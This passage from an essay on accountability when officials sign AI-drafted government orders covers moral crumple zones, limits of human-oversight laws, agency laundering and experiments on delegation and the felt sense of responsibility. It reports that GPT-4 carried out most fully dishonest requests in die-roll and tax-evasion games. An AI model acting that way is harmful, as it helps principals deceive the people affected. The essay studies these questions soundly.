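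Their framework has three rules. Agencies should keep clear and just lines of human accountability. They should make sure that the people who work with AI systems can verify that the systems work correctly. And they should use AI only where it does not make the bureaucracy less legitimate or less able to provide long-term stability. Hollis could satisfy the second rule without understanding the model by comparing the order with the file, but twelve minutes might not be enough time to do so. An agency could formally follow the first rule by naming her as the accountable official while giving her too little time to check anything.

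Schmitz and Bryson also acknowledge that bureaucracies diffuse responsibility on purpose. They draw on the "public service bargain", in which officials accept limits on their discretion and carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. If Hollis feels little responsibility for an order that looks compliant, this older bargain may be the cause rather than the AI system.

Involving many people in a decision can also be useful. Schmitz and Bryson cite the argument that bureaucracies benefit from officials with different moral outlooks, some of whom will question an instruction or report wrongdoing, and they warn that AI could reduce this variety. Because colleagues no longer prepare Pruitt's order, it has more contributors outside the agency but fewer people inside who might object. The bigger problem may therefore be that too few of the people who share in the decision ever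 see the file.

Giving people specific duties could help. The agency could make the payments office responsible for labelling back payments, the lawyer for updating the instructions, and Hollis for checking the source of any income that would end a benefit. They might act more readily on a duty they had accepted, as people did in Moriarty's experiment after agreeing to watch a stranger's belongings, but Hollis's duty would cover forty files a day.

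## The view that blame is loaded on the approver

If Hollis's agency makes her responsible for checking the source of every income figure, it also has someone to blame when she misses one. Several writers think this is the main effect of human approval. They argue that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it, even if that person had little control over what went wrong.

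### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly take the blame, but that this protects the technology's reputation. She thinks this can happen by accident or by design, and she writes mainly about public blame, not legal liability.

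Her most detailed example is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009. The flight computers on this kind of aircraft normally override any pilot action that would cause a stall. About an hour and a half into the flight, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without their readings, so the aircraft gave control to the pilots and switched off the stall protection. Two of the three pilots were fairly junior and had flown mostly in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying.

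One of them pulled the nose up and kept doing so after the stall warning sounded, although escaping a stall requires pointing the nose down. The other tried to take over, but neither could feel through his own controls what the other was doing. The angle of the wings to the oncoming air reached 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

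French investigators attributed the crash to the frozen sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus had already found that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but CNN mentioned this only in the second half of its story.

Elish argues that the rules of aviation encourage this kind of blame. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 worked correctly, so any failure had to be the pilots'.

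In May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it found no indisputable causal link between their "imprudence" and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The legal battle was expected to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). So a moral crumple zone need not be permanent, but the conviction came almost 17 years after the crash, and a correction that slow would be little use to an official who had lost her job.

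Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo whose own automatic braking would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber's self-driving mode disabled that feature. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

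Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. According to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020), federal safety investigators considered her failure the main cause of the crash. She eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' supervised probation, Billeaud and Snow report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. Vasquez may have deserved some blame, since prosecutors accused her of being distracted by her phone, which she had denied using. Elish objects that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs help, and that Uber chose to create a job that required it.

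Not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The machine had indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so the operators could hardly have known about the overdoses. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly when an accident is publicised immediately and the operator seems to have been able to prevent it.

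Pruitt's order meets only one of these conditions. The bank record on page 31 makes Hollis's mistake look easy to prevent, but one wrongly ended benefit would not make the news. If the tool made the same mistake thousands of times, the pattern would probably emerge slowly, as it did with the Therac-25, and investigators might trace it to the vendor. Hollis also has more control than the pilots did, because she faces no emergency and the order has no effect until she signs it. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that operators can get too much of the blame, but not how often this happens. None of her cases involves an official signing a document.

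### Green's case against oversight rules

Laws that require a human to approve a machine's decision are supposed to protect people like Pruitt. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy texts, including laws, bills and guidance documents, and identifies three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can often get around by having someone sign everything. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines this precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

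Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to judge automated advice well, which they mostly fail to do. In the studies he reviews, people often follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations can make them trust a wrong recommendation more. He concludes that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems seem safe to adopt. When those systems go wrong, the blame falls on front-line staff, although agency leaders and vendors made the decisions that mattered most.

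He describes how the Austrian employment service defended an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the result only a "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency that argues this way can take credit for the system's successes and blame its staff for the failures.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use such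 a system.

Green's argument only partly applies to Hollis. Most of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and a reviewer can't look up whether those are right. He says that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, but that seems wrong for Pruitt's order, because comparing an income figure with a bank record is easier than writing the whole order, if Hollis has time and thinks to do it. But Green also argues that accountability would shift even if reviewers caught every error, because their success would make it harder to ask whether the agency should be using the system.

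His remedy is to make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and to require public review and approval of that justification. If something then went wrong, people would ask why the agency had adopted the system as well as why an official had missed the mistake. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, also wants governments to set limits before a system goes into use, because earlier choices have already shaped the results that a final reviewer sees. For Pruitt, such a limit might stop the tool from drafting an order to end a benefit until someone has identified the source of every payment.

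### How might an exposed approver behave?

Neither Elish nor Green says much about whether officials would refuse to sign. If Hollis expects people to blame her, she might check more carefully and refuse bad orders, or she might sign them anyway and protect herself with paperwork. She might also not realize how much blame she could face until something goes wrong.

Suppose the approver cares only about avoiding blame. Let *p* be the probability that a draft is wrong, *S* the blame she expects for signing a wrong order, and *R* the blame she expects for rejecting a correct one. She would reject the draft when *pS* > (1 − *p*)*R*. If one draft in ten is wrong and she hasn't checked this one, she would reject it only if *S* were more than nine times *R*. Once she has read page 31, *p* is close to 1, and even a small *S* is enough. The threat of blame would therefore work mainly by giving her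 a reason to read the file, which doesn't help if she has no time to read it.

Hollis is likely to approve defensively if she thinks following the system is easier to excuse than overruling it. If she rejects a correct order and the agency overpays Pruitt, the mistake is clearly hers. If she signs an incorrect one, she can say she relied on the tool the agency gave her and completed its checklist. The pilots and Vasquez suggest that this excuse might not work, but her decision depends on whether she expects it to.

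The official may also not think about blame. She can know for years that she is formally accountable, as Nevada's referees are, without imagining what that would mean in a scandal. Then the risk of blame can't affect whether she signs Pruitt's order, though it could still affect colleagues who saw her blamed.

The formula also leaves out who does the blaming. If her director wants an order signed whether or not it is lawful, Hollis may expect more trouble for refusing an unlawful order than for signing it. Fear of blame would then push her towards signing. This matters most in the most serious cases, such as an attempt to seize power illegitimately, because the people giving the unlawful orders may also control promotions and discipline. An official would then need some other reason to refuse, such as feeling that the act would be her own or expecting a later government to prosecute her for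 complying.

### Is a named approver still worth having?

The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, do not take a position on whether people or algorithms should make decisions. They do argue that lawmakers who put a human into an automated process should say what the human is for, and they identify nine possible roles. In Hollis's case, these might look as follows:

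| Role | What it would mean for Hollis |
| --- | --- |
| Corrective | Finding the back payment and refusing to sign |
| Resilience | Stopping the system, or doing its work by hand, if it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Giving Pruitt reasons that he can accept or contest |
| Dignitary | Making sure that a person has considered his case |
| Accountability | Answering for the order if it is wrong |
| Stand-in | Showing that the agency has done something about the risks of automation |
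| Friction | Slowing the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keeping her job |
| Interface | Helping Pruitt deal with the system |

The approver would need different things for each role. To correct errors, she must be able to change the outcome. To justify decisions, she must understand how the system reached them, but she doesn't need the power to change them. If the agency only wants someone to absorb liability, she just needs to be present.

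Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold the human responsible if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time to make the final decision". Hollis can refuse, the information is in her file, and presumably she has the judgement. But twelve minutes a file may not be enough time. If the agency gave her an hour and she still didn't open the bank record, it would be hard to call her a moral crumple zone.

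This suggests a named approver can be worth having even if the agency sometimes blames her unfairly. Pruitt would know whose decision to challenge. The agency could not end benefits faster than its officials could sign the orders, and some officials would catch mistakes. Elish herself considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, because society can't hold machines accountable in a way that serves justice.

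Michigan's experience gives this some support. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and, if they did not respond, to start taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person reviewed the case. The cases that staff reviewed may have differed from the others, and 44% is still a very high error rate, but the gap is large. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to have a person involved in every finding of fraud.

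Requiring human approval can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. In a Texas case, teachers won a claim that an algorithm used to evaluate them violated due process because they couldn't find out how it reached its results. Crootof and colleagues warn that having a human in the process makes such challenges harder. A company can also reduce its liability by adding a human who has no real influence. Doctors who follow an algorithm's wrong diagnosis are currently more likely to be liable than its developer, which gives developers a reason to leave the final decision to a doctor. By contrast, IDx-DR gives diagnoses without a doctor's involvement, and its maker carries malpractice insurance.

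Some legal proposals would therefore move liability away from the approver. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, would shift it to people outside the loop, whose choices determine how safe an AI product is. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human oversight often fails for reasons beyond the human's control, and that the law should avoid "scapegoating" the people involved. An agency could follow this advice and still keep Hollis as a named approver. The agency and the vendor could compensate Pruitt, and Hollis would answer only for failing to make checks that she had time to make. That would be fairer to Hollis, though she might then check less carefully.

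### How could anyone tell this view from the others?

Unlike the moral buffer, which concerns how Hollis feels about the order, the moral crumple zone concerns whom other people blame, so the most direct test of Elish's idea would ask outsiders. Researchers could describe Pruitt's order to them and vary whether the approver had an hour, twelve minutes or one minute to check it. If people blame approvers in proportion to their control, the approver should get much less blame with one minute than with an hour. If approvers are moral crumple zones, the time should make little difference.

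Researchers could also vary how many other contributors the description mentions. As they add the vendor, the lawyer and the payments office, Hollis's share of the blame should fall if responsibility spreads among the contributors, but stay about the same if blame is loaded on the approver.

Another test could be how officials react when their agency announces that it has disciplined someone for signing a wrong order. Officials who sign bad orders because the acts don't feel like their own should react little, since the announcement brings them no closer to Pruitt and the drafts are still someone else's work. Officials who are trying to avoid blame should react strongly, but a rise in refusals would not by itself show that they were better at stopping bad orders. Those who are checking more carefully should reject more wrong orders and few extra correct ones, while those who are merely frightened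 may reject more of both.

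## The view that AI lets superiors hide their own decisions

Suppose the error in Pruitt's order was deliberate. Hollis's director wanted to cut spending, so he had the vendor set the tool to count every deposit as income unless someone had labelled it otherwise. He knew this would end the benefits of many people who still qualified. When reporters ask, he answers that a neutral system found the ineligible claimants and that a trained official approved every order. The director made the decision, but nobody outside his office can see that, and Hollis may well get the blame.

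### What counts as agency laundering?

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare such behaviour to money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of a legitimate business to hide where it came from. In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the chair of a university department has authority over the curriculum and wants to abolish a subject without facing the colleagues who care about it. She appoints a committee whose members she knows will abolish it, and then tells her colleagues that the committee decided.

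On their definition, someone launders her agency when all of these conditions hold:

1. She is morally responsible for some domain.
2. She ensures that another process, person or organisation has a causal role in that domain.
3. She attributes morally relevant qualities to it, such as neutrality or reliability, either openly or by implication.
4. She thereby obscures how far she herself caused what happened.
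5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for events she is responsible for.

The fifth condition reflects their view that being responsible for something means owing other people one's reasons for it. The chair's colleagues can't ask why she wanted to abolish the subject, because she seems only to have appointed a committee. That is wrong even if the subject deserved to be abolished. Rubel and colleagues contrast her with a chair who also knows how any committee would vote, but appoints one because she believes in running the department democratically. The second chair's role may be just as hard to see, but she only has to explain appointing the committee, so she hasn't laundered anything.

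This differs from the problem of many hands, in which perhaps none of the contributors intends Pruitt's loss. In the laundering case, the director settled the outcome, and the other contributors make his part harder to find. Giving each of them a precise duty, as Thompson's approach suggests, would not help much if nobody asked who chose the setting. Rubel and colleagues add that claiming nobody is responsible can also be a way of laundering. For example, a manufacturer that sold a learning machine without testing it properly might say that the machine was too opaque for anyone to predict.

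### Houston's teacher scores

Their main government example is the Houston school district, which began rating teachers partly by software in the 2011–12 school year. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), a private company, SAS, compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for that grade or course. The district defined teachers as ineffective if the result, divided by its standard error, was −2 or below. In 2012 it set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of teachers with ineffective ratings, and it evaluated principals on whether the district met that goal.

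Rubel and colleagues argue that the district met all five conditions. As an employer it was responsible for hiring and firing, it gave the scores a role in both, and it defended them as a reliable measure of student progress. They think this defence obscured the district's own part, because students' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on test scores. Finally, the district told dismissed teachers they were ineffective, which was a faulty explanation because the scores were too weak to show that.

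Teachers had no way to check their scores. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and would not reveal them even to the district, which admitted that it never audited the scores. The teachers' own expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access than a teacher would. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because that meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might have changed other teachers' results.

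The fourth condition is the hardest to establish here. Houston's officials could not have known which teachers the software would mark down, whereas the department chair knew what her committee would decide. The officials also wrote their wish to remove low scorers openly into the district's policy on renewing contracts. Rubel and colleagues don't accuse Uber of laundering when its app reminds drivers of their earnings goals, partly because Uber has been open about the practice. Houston was similarly open about its policy, though it could not explain any particular score. It looks more like an employer relying on software it didn't understand than one hiding a decision.

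The scores did not fully determine which teachers left either. Over three years the district "exited" 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of the teachers it defined as ineffective, so about three-quarters of them stayed even in the last of those years. Principals may have resisted removing these teachers or had nobody to replace them with.

Education Week (2017) reported that the teachers' union had sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. The court found that the evidence supported the teachers' complaint about uncheckable scores, so it refused to dismiss that complaint before a trial. This ruling was narrower than Rubel and colleagues suggest when they write that the court agreed the district had violated the teachers' rights. The two sides then settled. The American Federation of Teachers said in a statement that this was the practical end of such teacher dismissals in Houston, because the district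 had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

A government body can use a score without laundering. In Wisconsin, a judge cited a commercial risk score when he gave Eric Loomis a sentence in the maximum range, but he also cited Loomis's conduct and record. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence. It required judges to support such scores with independent factors, and barred them from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think this left responsibility with the judge. They would have counted it as laundering if he had thought just as carefully but written only that he agreed with the score.

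### Is the director laundering, or Hollis?

The director meets the conditions easily. He is responsible for how the agency ends benefits, he gave the tool a role in that, and he calls it neutral so that nobody asks about the setting. Hollis's signature helps him too. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, point out that a human in the loop can be a means of laundering just as a machine can. The director can say that the tool is accurate and that Hollis was careful, even if he gave her no time to be.

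It is less clear that Hollis could launder a decision, because the agency brought in the tool without giving her a say. But suppose she found the back payment on page 31, signed anyway to keep the queue moving, and told Pruitt that the system had found him over the limit. She would be using the tool to avoid explaining her own choice, much like a judge who wrote only that he agreed with the score. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a superior or an approver is using the tool to hide a decision, as with the humanities grants that US officials cancelled in 2025.

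Who is doing the laundering affects whether Hollis can refuse. If she is, she has noticed the wrong and decided to go along with it, but if the director is, she may not know there is anything to refuse. An official who receives an unlawful instruction can at least see that a superior wants something unlawful. Hollis sees the effect of the director's setting only as an income figure that looks like an ordinary error. She would have to see many similar errors, or the setting itself, to recognise a policy. She could feel entirely responsible for Pruitt's order and correct it, and the policy would still apply to everyone whose file went to a colleague.

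### Do people use AI to avoid responsibility?

None of this shows that superiors want to hide behind AI. The largest set of relevant experiments comes from a 2025 paper in *Nature* by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and their colleagues, who ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development summarises them in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more if the number reported was higher. Some reported the result themselves, while others chose how to instruct a machine that reported it for them.

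| How the participant reported the roll | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported it personally | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player's data to train it on | About half |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

People cheated more when they could do so without explicitly asking for it. The director's position resembles the last row if he can ask the vendor to "reduce overpayments" and leave the rest to the tool. But vagueness may matter more than AI, because a director can give human subordinates vague goals too. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI, there was only some evidence that participants' intentions were worse with the AI.

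The difference was much clearer in how often agents followed the instructions. Human agents, who could earn a bonus for complying, followed 42% of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a tax-evasion game, the figures were 26% and 61%. These models are now old, so current ones might refuse more or less often. Still, the result suggests that, guilt aside, a superior may prefer AI because it is more likely to carry out dishonest requests. If a director asked his human drafters to miscount income, several might refuse.

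In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman tested whether people use AI to ease their conscience. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the stranger a payment code. About 35% did so, although it made the experiment much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less. A control group could use an ordinary computer program in the same way, which helped isolate the effect of treating the AI as an agent. People with more generous dispositions were more likely to involve the AI. This makes it harder to attribute the lower payments to selfish people choosing the AI, and fits the idea that those with the most guilt to avoid gain the most from sharing it.

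Some people delegate moral decisions even when their own pay is not at stake. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people to choose between two donations, a $5 mosquito net for one child and $7 of vitamin A for seven children. The choice did not affect participants' own pay, and they could delegate it without learning the result. In the first study, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was another participant. In a larger study in Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to an AI and 18.32% to another participant. Those who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than those who did not, and the gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI. But people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate, so this doesn't show that delegating made anyone feel less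 responsible.

Delegating to a machine may also protect people from others' judgement. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), a laboratory experiment in which participants could punish one another, reports that decision-makers shed guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to people. However, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more prosocial behaviour with delegation in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

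### From paid games to a government office

In most of these experiments, the participant who delegated also decided what to delegate, so she was more like the director than like Hollis, who neither chose the tool nor set its goal.

Whether the director chose to use AI might not matter much. In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan says that participants who had to delegate cheated at very similar rates to those who chose to. So a director whose government requires him to use AI could still be tempted to give it a vague goal. But those participants still picked the instruction, which Hollis can't do.

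In an experiment closer to her job, people oversaw a simulated AI. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that they felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. They deliberately did nothing in just 44 of 2,800 decisions, probably because doing nothing could not resolve the situation. Hollis can protect Pruitt by doing nothing, so she might feel more responsible than the participants did, unless her workload makes refusing seem unrealistic.

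Laundering may also be less common in government than in a laboratory. The director doesn't keep Pruitt's benefit himself, although he may gain in other ways, such as by meeting a savings target. He leaves emails and contracts that could expose him, while a participant who misreports a die roll risks little. In a fictional decision about layoffs that Hüholt and Szech describe, people acting for others were less keen to delegate to AI than people deciding for themselves. Officials nearly always act for others. About 75% of participants who had done the die-roll and tax tasks both ways said they would rather do such tasks themselves. But a director can apply one setting to thousands of files, so laundering could do a lot of harm even if it is rare.

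### Relying on a tool in good faith

Many officials presumably adopt AI because they think it will do the job better, so it seems unfair to call them launderers if laundering requires an attempt to escape questions. Rubel and colleagues agree that relying on AI in good faith can be innocent. They imagine an agency that replaces arbitrary human predictions of reoffending with a risk-assessment system and admits the system's biases. The agency still has to explain why it adopted the system, but it has not hidden that decision.

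They leave open whether someone can launder by accident, though they think their definition allows it. Including accidental cases makes the concept easier to apply, since nobody has to prove what the director was thinking, but it weakens the accusation. A director who honestly overrated the tool and explained it badly might meet all five conditions. It seems better to use the definition to find decisions that nobody has explained, and to treat the director's purpose as a separate question about how much he deserves blame. Records may not settle that question. Rahwan notes that a log showing someone told an AI to "maximize my profit" does not show whether they meant it to cheat.

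Officials can also sincerely trust an AI while using it to avoid a decision. In Hüholt and Szech's first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, although they knew almost nothing about how it worked. Only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Their second study suggests that people hold such beliefs partly because they are convenient. Among people who could delegate to an AI, the average rating of AI's ability to make such decisions was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a human, it was 2.47 in both cases. The shift is small, but it suggests that a director could sincerely believe in his tool partly because he would rather not make the cuts himself.

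How the director responds to questions may be more informative than his original motive. If a journalist asks why the agency counts unlabelled deposits as income, a director acting in good faith can give his reasons, show how he tested the rule and change it if it is wrong. If the director only repeats that the tool is accurate and that Hollis signed the orders, he hasn't explained the rule.

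## Do approvers feel less responsible?

If machine preparation creates a moral buffer, or if responsibility spreads across many contributors, Hollis should feel less responsible for Pruitt's order than an official who had written it herself. In experiments with electric shocks, simulated aircraft and imaginary battlefields, psychologists have measured how responsible people feel when a machine or a superior takes over part of a decision. None of the participants signed an official order, so how well the results apply to Hollis depends heavily on how closely each experiment resembles her job.

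### Measuring agency in milliseconds

The simplest method is to ask people how responsible they feel. But Hollis might play down her responsibility to avoid blame, or claim it because she knows that a conscientious official should. Many researchers therefore also measure the sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and its effects. They do this using intentional binding, which is people's tendency to judge the delay between a key press and a tone as shorter when they chose to press the key than when the movement was not their own choice.

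Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, used this method to study people acting on orders. Participants took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent could press one key to harm the victim and earn some money, or another key to do neither. The harm was a financial loss in one group and a painful electric shock in the other. The shocks were real, unlike Milgram's. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after each key press, and the agent estimated the delay. Sometimes the agent chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter stood next to them and told them which key to press.

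On average, the agents judged the delay to be 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 milliseconds when they followed orders. The longer estimate suggests that following orders weakened their sense of agency. Their estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those in a control condition with passive movements. In a second experiment, the agents also rated their responsibility at 87% when they chose freely and 35% when they followed orders. In this case, the ratings were consistent with the delay estimates.

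Time estimates and responsibility ratings don't have to agree, because they measure different things. A time estimate reflects the experience of causing one event, usually within a second or so. A responsibility rating is a considered judgement about a whole episode, and people can take into account what they knew, what their role required and how their answer will look. Hollis could experience her signature as a routine click and still sincerely say that she is responsible for Pruitt's loss. Felt responsibility is therefore closer to the rating than to the time estimate.

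### Pressing the button for an autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied both measures to automation. Thirteen people from the French aerospace lab, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. Whenever another aircraft blocked the route, someone or something had to choose a new heading, enter it and press a button to put it into effect. Between 750 and 2,250 milliseconds later, a message announced whether this had resolved the conflict. The experimenters varied how much of the work the autopilot did:

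| Level of automation | Chose the heading | Entered it | Pressed the button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Second | Autopilot | Participant | Participant |
| Third | Autopilot | Autopilot | Participant |
| Full | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

With each increase in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer and said they had done less to cause the manoeuvre. At the third level they were in much the same position as Hollis: the machine had chosen and prepared the manoeuvre, but nothing happened until they pressed the button. They had pressed the same button at the first two levels, so it was losing the earlier steps that weakened their sense of agency. This is some of the best evidence that losing authorship matters even when a person keeps the final step.

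However, the participants rated how far they had caused the manoeuvre, not whether they should be held responsible for it. They had done less, so their lower ratings may have been accurate. Nobody could get hurt, and each person completed only nine trials at each level. The experiment also gave them no reason to refrain from pressing the button, whereas Hollis is supposed to decide whether the order is right.

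Automation can also strengthen the sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a game in which people moved a dot that responded to their commands after a delay. They felt more in control when the computer ignored their incorrect commands than when it carried out all of them. Perhaps people feel more agency when a machine helps them do what they already intended. If so, it would matter whether Hollis made up her mind about Pruitt before she saw the draft. A Nevada referee who has heard the evidence and reached a view could feel that the tool is only writing up that decision, whereas Hollis gets her first impression of the case from the draft order.

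### Choosing, obeying and passing on orders

Hollis signs an order that she didn't write and that a payment system carries out. Experiments with more than two roles help separate the effect of choosing an act from the effect of performing it.

*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) reports an experiment in which 36 women, in groups of three, took turns as commander, agent and victim. When commanders decided whether the agent should give a shock, they rated their responsibility at 81.5%, not significantly below the 89% they gave when they chose and pressed the key themselves. But their time estimates were almost the same as when they just watched an agent choose freely (477 and 475 milliseconds), so the estimates gave no sign that commanders experienced the shock as their own act.

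Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders knew they ought to feel responsible and answered accordingly. Another explanation they offer is that the commanders gave spoken orders while the agents pressed a key. Binding may depend partly on moving one's own hand. If so, the commanders' time estimates are weak evidence that their ratings were insincere. Giving orders also didn't consistently make people harsher. In this experiment, commanders ordered slightly more shocks than they gave as free agents, but they ordered fewer in a second experiment, where they sent their orders by pressing a key.

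Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, looked at people who pass on someone else's order. Participants pressed a button that told another person whether to shock a victim, whose hand they could see on video. In one condition they chose which order to send, and in another the experimenter told them. In a third condition they chose, but a robot carried out the order. There were 40 participants in the first study and 48 in the second. Together with the earlier experiments, their responsibility ratings form a fairly clear pattern:

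| What the participant did | 2016 | 2018 | 2022, first study | 2022, second study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose and acted | 87% | 89% | – | – |
| Chose, and a person acted | – | 81.5% | 81% | 76% |
| Chose, and a robot acted | – | – | 82% | 86% |
| Passed on an order | – | – | 56% | 56% |
| Acted on an order | 35% | 41% | – | – |

People felt responsible for what they had chosen even when someone else carried it out, and much less responsible for what someone else had chosen. Using a robot to carry out the choice made no clear difference in the first 2022 study, but in the second it raised responsibility ratings by about 11 points. Perhaps participants felt they had nobody to share the responsibility with. Automating what happens after Hollis signs, such as stopping the payment, may therefore not make her feel less responsible, and could make her feel more so. The robot condition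 can't show what happens when a machine does the work before she signs.

If Hollis sees the draft as the agency's decision, she is passing on an order, like the people who felt 56% responsible, but if she sees it as a proposal, she is choosing, more like the commanders. The 56% may be too low for her, because the experimenter had asked those participants to obey, while her job is to stop bad orders. Even so, ten of the 40 people in the first study refused to pass on at least some of the orders to give a shock. But they saw the victim's hand twitch after each shock, and Hollis will never see what happens to Pruitt.

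Binding did not differ between people who chose and people who passed on orders. But the researchers could use the time estimates of only 28 of the 48 participants, because the others judged the delays too poorly or gave too few or too many shocks for a reliable comparison. *Neural correlates of the sense of agency*, a later brain-imaging study, found weaker binding under orders both in people who carried them out and in people in the commander's role. That study was also small, with 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, according to AlphaGalileo's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* So it remains unclear whether passing on an order weakens binding.

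Brain scans in the 2022 study gave limited support to the idea that distance matters. Caspar and colleagues found no clear difference between the three roles in how people's brains responded to the victim's pain. People passing on orders did show a weaker response than people in an earlier experiment who had freely chosen to give the shocks and pressed the key themselves. But that comparison uses different groups of people, and both choice and distance varied between them.

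### Does working in a hierarchy change the feeling?

Most of these participants were young civilians who had just met the person giving the orders, whereas Hollis has spent years in an organisation with rules and superiors. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) repeated the shock experiment with 38 junior cadets and 39 civilian students. The students showed stronger binding when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The cadets showed no difference, because their binding was weak even when they chose freely. It didn't matter whether an officer or a civilian gave the orders.

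In a second study, junior cadets and privates again showed no difference, but senior cadets showed one. Caspar and colleagues suggest that officers learn to see themselves as accountable. Because the study compared different people at different stages of their careers, the senior cadets might instead have been the kind of people who finish training. But junior cadets who later stayed in the military had a weaker sense of agency than those who left, which is the opposite of what that explanation predicts.

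If the same applies to civil servants, which nobody has shown, a strict hierarchy might weaken Hollis's sense of agency even over decisions that are formally hers, leaving less for AI preparation to reduce. In that case, an agency could also address the problem by training approvers as decision-makers instead of as the last step in a queue. People also differ in how orders affect them. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues found that people with more activity in part of the frontal lobe kept a stronger sense of agency under orders, with a similar association for how responsible people said they felt.

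### When an AI advises on an attack
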